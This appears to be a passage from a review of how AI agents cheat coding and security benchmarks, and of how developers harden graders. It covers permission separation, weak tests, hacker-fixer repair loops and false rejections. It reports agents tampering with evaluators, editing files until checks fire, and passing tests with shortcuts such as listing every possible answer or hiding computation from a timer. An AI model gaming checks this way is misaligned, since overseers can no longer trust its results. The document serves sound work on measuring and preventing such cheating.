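Removing permissions in the wrong order can backfire. *RECEIPT* (2026) describes a system in which an agent looks for cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run code in another person's browser. The researchers added protections one after another on 27 web applications and measured precision, the share of confirmed flaws that were real.

| Who or what confirms a flaw | Precision |
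|---|---|
| The agent itself | 45% |
| A browser, which checks whether the injected code ran | 9% |
| The browser, in an isolated environment | 19% |
| The same, with limits on what the demonstration attack may do | 44% |
| The same, with separate user roles | 100% |

The browser check confirmed far more false flaws than the agent's opinion did, though the check seems more objective. The agent no longer gave the verdict, but it still controlled the evidence the check relied on. It often used commands on the server to change the database or the files until the check fired, without exploiting any flaw.

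Only the complete set of protections clearly improved on self-assessment. Each row keeps the earlier protections, so the rise in precision from 44% to 100% when user roles were added doesn't show that user roles would achieve much alone. Precision doesn't measure how many real flaws the system missed, so a system that found only a few could still score 100%.

### What separation costs

**Running time.** Atinafu and Cohen found that locking the evaluator increased the median running time by 25–31% with their ordinary agents, while denying access to the test data added a few percent. When the agent made no changes, both locks together added about 2%. The researchers attribute the difference to extra rounds of evaluation and trusted scoring when an agent edits the code. Some of it may be an artefact, since a tampered evaluator in the unlocked runs could have finished sooner than a genuine one.

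**Building the separation.** Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 tasks for about $3,000 in total, which is about as much as a single evaluation on those tasks would cost. Thaman puts the cost of one run of a frontier model at $5 to $50, so running an agent once on each task would cost $900 to $9,000. Developers pay for this work only once, though the $3,000 doesn't include the time of people who check the conversions.

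A simpler separation can be largely automatic. Zeng and colleagues run each task's reference solution in a temporary environment, record which files it changes and build a sandbox that receives only those files. This may fail a correct solution that changes different files. To reduce this risk, they also collect genuine solutions, after replaying each one and checking that it didn't cheat.

BenchShield's scan of a task package for weaknesses costs about $2 per task and takes 2.5 to 7 minutes. A developer could use it to decide which tasks need stricter separation, though it will miss some weaknesses.

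Hiding the tests lowered honest success in ImpossibleBench, whereas Thaman's four measures together had no clear effect on it. This is probably because programmers use tests in their work, while Thaman mostly took away things that an honest agent doesn't need. Blocking the network falls between the two, since honest agents also use the network.

The table below collects the results. Its percentages can't be ranked against one another because some count runs, some successful attacks and some task packages.

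| Permission removed | Cheating prevented | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing how the score is computed | Scripted tampering fell from 100% to 0%, and ordinary agents' from 50% to 0% | 25–31% more running time | Controlled, but only three tasks and two small, old models (Atinafu and Cohen) |
| Reading test data during training | Scripted leakage fell from 100% to 0% | A few percent more running time | Same experiment; ordinary agents never tried this route |
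| Reading the tests | Cheating fell to near zero | Lower honest success | Controlled, but on impossible tasks with models from 2025 (Zhong and colleagues) |
| Editing the tests | Most of the Claude models' cheating, but at most 58% of GPT-5's | No clear loss of honest success | Same experiment; the shares assume that agents don't switch methods |
| Retrying after feedback | Cheating fell from 38% to 33% | 3 points of honest success | Same benchmark, averaged over its models |
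| Reaching grading data and files, forging steps and submitting malformed output | Cheating fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs | No clear loss of success | Controlled, with 13 models from 2025 or earlier (Thaman) |
| Sharing an environment with the grader | 82–95% of exposed packages on four conditions; 3–81% of new attacks | About $10 per task for SplitBench's stricter version | A review of past runs (Zheng and colleagues) and an experiment with one attacker (Zeng and colleagues) |
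| Administrator rights | About half of exposed packages on two conditions | Not measured; unsuitable for tasks that need these rights | Review of past runs only |
| Writing to task files | About a third of exposed packages on one condition | Not measured | Review of past runs only |
| Using the network | 2% of exposed packages, but probably far more where answers are online | Loss of documentation and other honest research | Depends heavily on the benchmark; Cursor's test closed two routes at once |

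## Weak tests that a separated grader still accepts

In Terminal-Bench's count-dataset-tokens task, an agent must count the tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in a dataset and write the total to a file. The test checks only that the correct number appears somewhere in the file. When Houlamy and colleagues attacked their converted version, one agent passed by writing a file containing every number below ten million.

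The acceptance condition was weak because the agent could meet it without doing the task. The permissions were correct, and the verifier applied the condition correctly. The agent never saw the expected answer or changed a test or the success state. A grader that checks only the result accepts both a shortcut and a real solution when both meet the condition.

### What weak tests accept

The attacks exposed weak tests in 34 of the 180 converted tasks. Six of them show how varied the gaps are.

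| Task | What the tests check | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Three fixed inputs | A table of the three answers |
| filter-js-from-html | That clean pages come back unchanged, and pages on which the filter finishes normally | A filter that refuses every page containing a script |
| git-leak-recovery | That standard Git commands no longer show a secret | A repository that still holds the secret, hidden from those commands |
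| model-extraction-relu-logits | A condition on the recovered rows of numbers | One empty row, for which the condition is true |
| scc-bounded-memory-spilling | The outputs, a temporary file and a line the program prints about its memory use | An invented line and a dummy file |
| geo-shapeindex-serialization | That a program can encode data and decode it again in the same process | A reference to the original data in memory |

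Some of these gaps are easy to close. The test for the last task could decode the data in a new process, where a reference to the old process's memory is useless. For polyglot-c-py, the verifier could generate new inputs from a secret seed for each run.

Other gaps remain no matter how many inputs the tests use. In yaegi-go-embed-directives, the agent had to add a feature to an interpreter for the Go programming language. The attacker's candidate instead sent any program that used the feature to the real Go compiler, which was also in the container, so the output was correct. The evaluator could prevent this by building the interpreter first and then running it in an environment without the compiler.

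Terminal-Bench accounts for 29 of the 34 weak tasks, which is 43% of its converted tasks. DeepSWE accounts for the other 5, which is 4% of its converted tasks. DeepSWE's tests are probably harder to pass with shortcuts because they compare many exact values, such as the 109 inputs in the ABS task. There are probably more than 34 weak tasks, because the attacker had so few attempts.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

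The trick of listing every answer was known before the attack on the token-counting task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, had published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which warns against it. They based the checklist on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience. It separates two conditions:

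- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.
- **Outcome validity:** a positive result from the tests really means that the agent completed the task.

The token-counting task lacks outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven and in task validity in seven.

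One of the ten was KernelBench, in which an agent writes fast programs, called kernels, for graphics processors. Its tests compare a kernel's output with a reference on random inputs. Zhu and colleagues found that these tests missed so many errors that KernelBench overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points. The choice of inputs matters as much as their number. The ReLU function, for example, returns zero for every negative number, so a test with only negative inputs can't distinguish a correct kernel from one that always returns zero.

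Zhu and colleagues also reported the 38% pass rate of an agent that does nothing on τ-bench's airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o passed only 35% of them.

Both figures are for the original 2024 benchmark. *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, warns that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults. A companion page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, describes a subset with the other 26. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers released corrected tasks in March 2026 and marked the original as outdated.

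These corrections may not have removed the reward for doing nothing. Most of the faults on Princeton's list are wrong answer keys and contradictory or unclear instructions. Some keys required the agent to cancel a flight that the rules did not allow it to cancel. Correcting such a key could even create another task that an idle agent passes.

### Checking that a test can fail

Developers usually confirm that the tests accept a reference solution, but this doesn't show that the tests would reject a wrong one.

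Shi and colleagues at Scale AI used coding models to write 603 checking programs for office documents, and every one gave the reference document full marks. For 38 of the tasks, the researchers then changed the most important number in the document, and none of the 38 programs failed the corrupted version. Twenty-five programs didn't detect the change. The other 13 did, but the wrong number was one item among many in a weighted average, so the score fell by at most 10.7%.

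Scale AI sells evaluation data, so it benefits from showing that good graders are hard to write. However, other developers can easily repeat the test on their own graders. Shi and colleagues recommend this kind of corruption test for every new checking program. They also recommend failing the whole document if an essential fact is wrong, whatever the other items score.

### The hacker-fixer loop

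A corruption test finds only the weaknesses its author thinks of. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, used agents to look for other weaknesses. They first asked three models to pass 1,968 tasks from five command-line benchmarks without doing the work. The models saw the instructions but not the grading code. They succeeded on 323 tasks (16%), sometimes by exploiting weak tests and sometimes by tampering with the grading.

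Zeng and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, later reported a higher count of 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%) from what appears to be the same audit. The count for Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. Both papers report 3,632 cheating runs, so the researchers presumably changed how they assigned runs to tasks that appear in several benchmarks.

Zhong and colleagues built a loop of three agents to repair such tasks. Their "verifier" also runs the tests, so it is a grader.

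1. **The hacker attacks.** It tries up to three times to earn full credit without doing the task, and can read the grading code in most rounds.
2. **The fixer repairs.** It studies a successful attack and changes the tests or the environment to block it.
3. **The solver checks.** It attempts the task honestly under the new tests. If it fails, the loop discards the repair and tells the fixer what went wrong.

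The loop then restarts with the repaired task. It ends when the hacker fails three times in a row or after ten rounds.

Without the solver, the fixer could block every attack by rejecting everything. The solver must work from the instructions and find its own solution, because a repair may accept the one solution the fixer has seen and reject others that are just as good.

The researchers used a small model, Gemini 3 Flash, in the loop and then attacked the repaired tasks with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which could not read the grading code.

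| Attempts that passed | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, attacks based on published exploits | 62 | 0 |
| KernelBench, attacks without hints | 76 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench, attacks based on published exploits | 50 | 39 |
| Terminal-Bench, attacks without hints | 39 | 17 |
| Terminal-Bench, honest attempts | 76 | 65 |

KernelBench improved more partly because all its tasks share one grader, so Zhong and colleagues could copy a repair from one task to the others, while Terminal-Bench's tasks need different tests. The trial that produced the zeros was also easy, because the researchers collected the attacks once and rescored the same submissions after each round, so the attacker could not respond to the repairs.

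### What an attacker can do after reading the repairs

Zeng and colleagues put each grader in a separate sandbox, ran a longer version of the loop, and let new attackers read the repaired grading code. On KernelBench, Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 81.1% of its attempts.

On their 102 Terminal-Bench tasks, Opus 5's success rate with the grading code fell from 96.1% after separation to 76.8% after two rounds of repair, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. More than half of that drop came in the first two rounds. The two other attackers, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still succeeded in 49.3% and 40.2% of attempts. The researchers had selected tasks that the loop's model could both solve and cheat on, so these rates don't show how common weak tests are across Terminal-Bench.

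One KernelBench task shows why the repairs took so many rounds. The agent has to write a fast kernel that averages the numbers in a large array. The original test checked the kernel's answers and then measured its speed. After a few repairs against tampering, the attacks turned to the test itself:

- The hacker wrote a kernel that answered correctly during the check but returned zeros during the timing. The fixer made the test check the answers during the timing too.
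- The hacker computed the correct answer once, stored it and returned it each time, since every timed run used the same input. The fixer gave each run a new input.
- The hacker then failed three times, and the loop ended. In the later evaluation, Opus 5 did the calculation on the computer's main processor, where the timer, which measured only the graphics processor, could not see it.

Each repair was sensible but left another way to look fast. As with BenchJack's repair rounds, the hacker's failure to find an exploit doesn't show that the task is secure.

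Even so, the loop cost an average of only $1.45 per Terminal-Bench task in recorded model fees, and it cut Opus 5's success in attempts made without the grading code by more than half.

### Does hiding the tests help?

On the repaired Terminal-Bench tasks, Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of attempts with the grading code and 12.1% without it, which is a strong argument for hiding the tests. SplitBench's results also support hiding them, since on 20 of the 34 weak tasks, only the attacker that had read the grading code succeeded. Safeguards stopped more of the attempts without the code, which may explain part of this difference. An agent under evaluation normally doesn't receive the code, so its chances of success are closer to 12.1%.

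However, an attacker succeeded on the other 14 weak tasks without having read the code. Many tests follow familiar patterns, so an agent can guess, for example, that a test will search a file for a number. A public benchmark's tests may also be in a model's training data, in which case they aren't hidden from the model.

Hiding also becomes less effective as the number of attempts grows. If a blind attempt finds a weakness with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts finds it is

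1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 1%, a single attempt will almost always miss the weakness, but 500 attempts have about a 99% chance of finding it at least once. An agent may make that many attempts at a task during training, and the first one that finds the weakness earns a reward that makes the agent more likely to exploit it again.

Zhong and colleagues describe a weakness in KernelBench that 49 blind attempts all missed. The score is the reference program's running time divided by the submission's, so an agent can raise it by slowing the reference down. A hacker that had read the grading code did this and got a reported speedup of 93,862 times. But even if each blind attempt had a 6% chance of success, all 49 would fail about 5% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the trick would stay hidden for long.

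Hiding the tests therefore mainly delays discovery. The delay is valuable in a benchmark that each agent attempts a few times, but much less so in a training environment. Secret inputs and answers help when an agent would have to do the task to produce the right output, and developers can replace them if they leak. Secrecy does less to protect a weak grading rule. In the token-counting task, the expected number was secret, but the attacker passed by listing every number it could be.

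People who look for weak tests should read everything, including the grading code. When Zeng and colleagues hid that code from the hacker in their loop, the repaired tasks were less secure even against blind attacks. Opus 5 succeeded in 25.8% of attempts, compared with 12.1% when the hacker could see the code.

### When stricter tests reject correct work

A stricter test can also reject honest solutions. Let *r* be the share of correctly solved attempts that the tests reject. The score from the earlier formula becomes

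*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*h*.

Repairing the tests lowers *h* but may raise *r*. In Zhong and colleagues' Terminal-Bench experiment, the pass rate for honest attempts fell from 76% to 65% after the repairs. In one task, the agent had to correct a logistic regression program. Some attackers had faked the signal that the calculation was finished, so the fixer added a test that compared intermediate values with a reference. The new test blocked the fake signal but also rejected solutions that used regularization, a standard way to keep a model from fitting noise.

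Like *h*, *r* can differ between agents and change their ranking. On KernelBench, the original grader accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts and 90% of Claude Opus 4.7's. After 11 rounds of repair, it accepted 94% of Gemini's but only 22% of Opus's. The repairs ran each measurement in a new thread, a separate line of execution within the program. For reasons unrelated to cheating, Opus tended to set up its own connection to a mathematics library, which stopped working when the thread changed, while Gemini tended to use a shared connection that still worked.

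Two rounds later, the grader blocked every attack but also rejected every honest attempt by both models. The loop did not detect this because Zhong and colleagues had used the stored reference solution instead of a solver to save time. The repairs had disabled the standard method for loading a new kernel, which the task's instructions demonstrate but the reference solution never used. The researchers then showed the fixer an honest kernel that the grader had rejected. After one more repair, the grader accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and 92% of Opus's, and still blocked every attack in the collection.

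Zeng and colleagues test each repair more thoroughly. A reviewer examines the change, the harness replays a collection of known honest solutions, and a new solver attempts the task from the instructions alone. Opus 5 honestly solved 93.1% of the original tasks, 91.2% of the tasks repaired with these checks, and 71.2% of those repaired without them. Attacks with the grading code succeeded 63.1% of the time with the checks and 57.5% without them, so a developer who measured only attacks would have chosen the worse grader.

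The new solver can catch errors that the replay misses. In an image-classifier task, one repair passed the replay of all 11 stored solutions, but the new solver's program needed a file that the repair had excluded from the handoff. The fixer added the file to the handoff list and kept the repair's protection against the attack.

False rejections also occur without any repair. ddkang, a blog that summarises the checklist, reports that some of OSWorld's graders checked for elements that websites had removed, so they marked correct actions as failures. This lowered agents' measured performance by 28 percentage points.

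Sometimes no test run inside the agent's container can distinguish honest work from a shortcut. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover it. An ordinary deletion looks the same from inside the container. The developers would have to observe the disk from outside or drop the task.

### Who may change the tests

Anyone who repairs a test needs write access to it, which the solver must never have. In Zhong and colleagues' loop, the fixer can edit the tests and the environment but not the task's instructions or the reference solution, and it works in its own container. The same model can serve as fixer and solver only if the two runs have separate permissions. The fixer also reads a record of the attack, much of which the hacker wrote, so it is exposed to the same risk of hidden instructions as a language model judge.

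Changes to the tests therefore need their own review. Zeng and colleagues' reviewer compares the old and new versions and blocks a repair that removes or weakens a check without an adequate replacement, conceals the tests, or demands more numerical precision than the benchmark does. Removing only the reviewer barely changed the measured rates, with honest success at 93.5% and attacks with the grading code at 66.3%. But those rates don't capture all the damage a bad repair does. If a fixer dropped a difficult requirement, more honest attempts would pass because the task had become easier.

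Reviewers also have to watch how repairs spread between tasks. In the eleventh round on KernelBench, the fixer found that an imported repair had disabled the standard loading method, so it narrowed the repair. In the next two rounds, it imported the broader version again from other tasks and overwrote its own correction. A shared repair needs a record of why it was changed and a test that fails if the old fault returns.

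Before adopting a new version of the tests, developers can run it on the stored candidates from earlier evaluations. A person should examine every verdict that changes, since the old test may have accepted a shortcut or the new one may be rejecting valid work. If the developers adopt the new version, they should give it a version number and regrade every agent on the leaderboard. Otherwise, an agent could gain or lose places only because it faced different tests.
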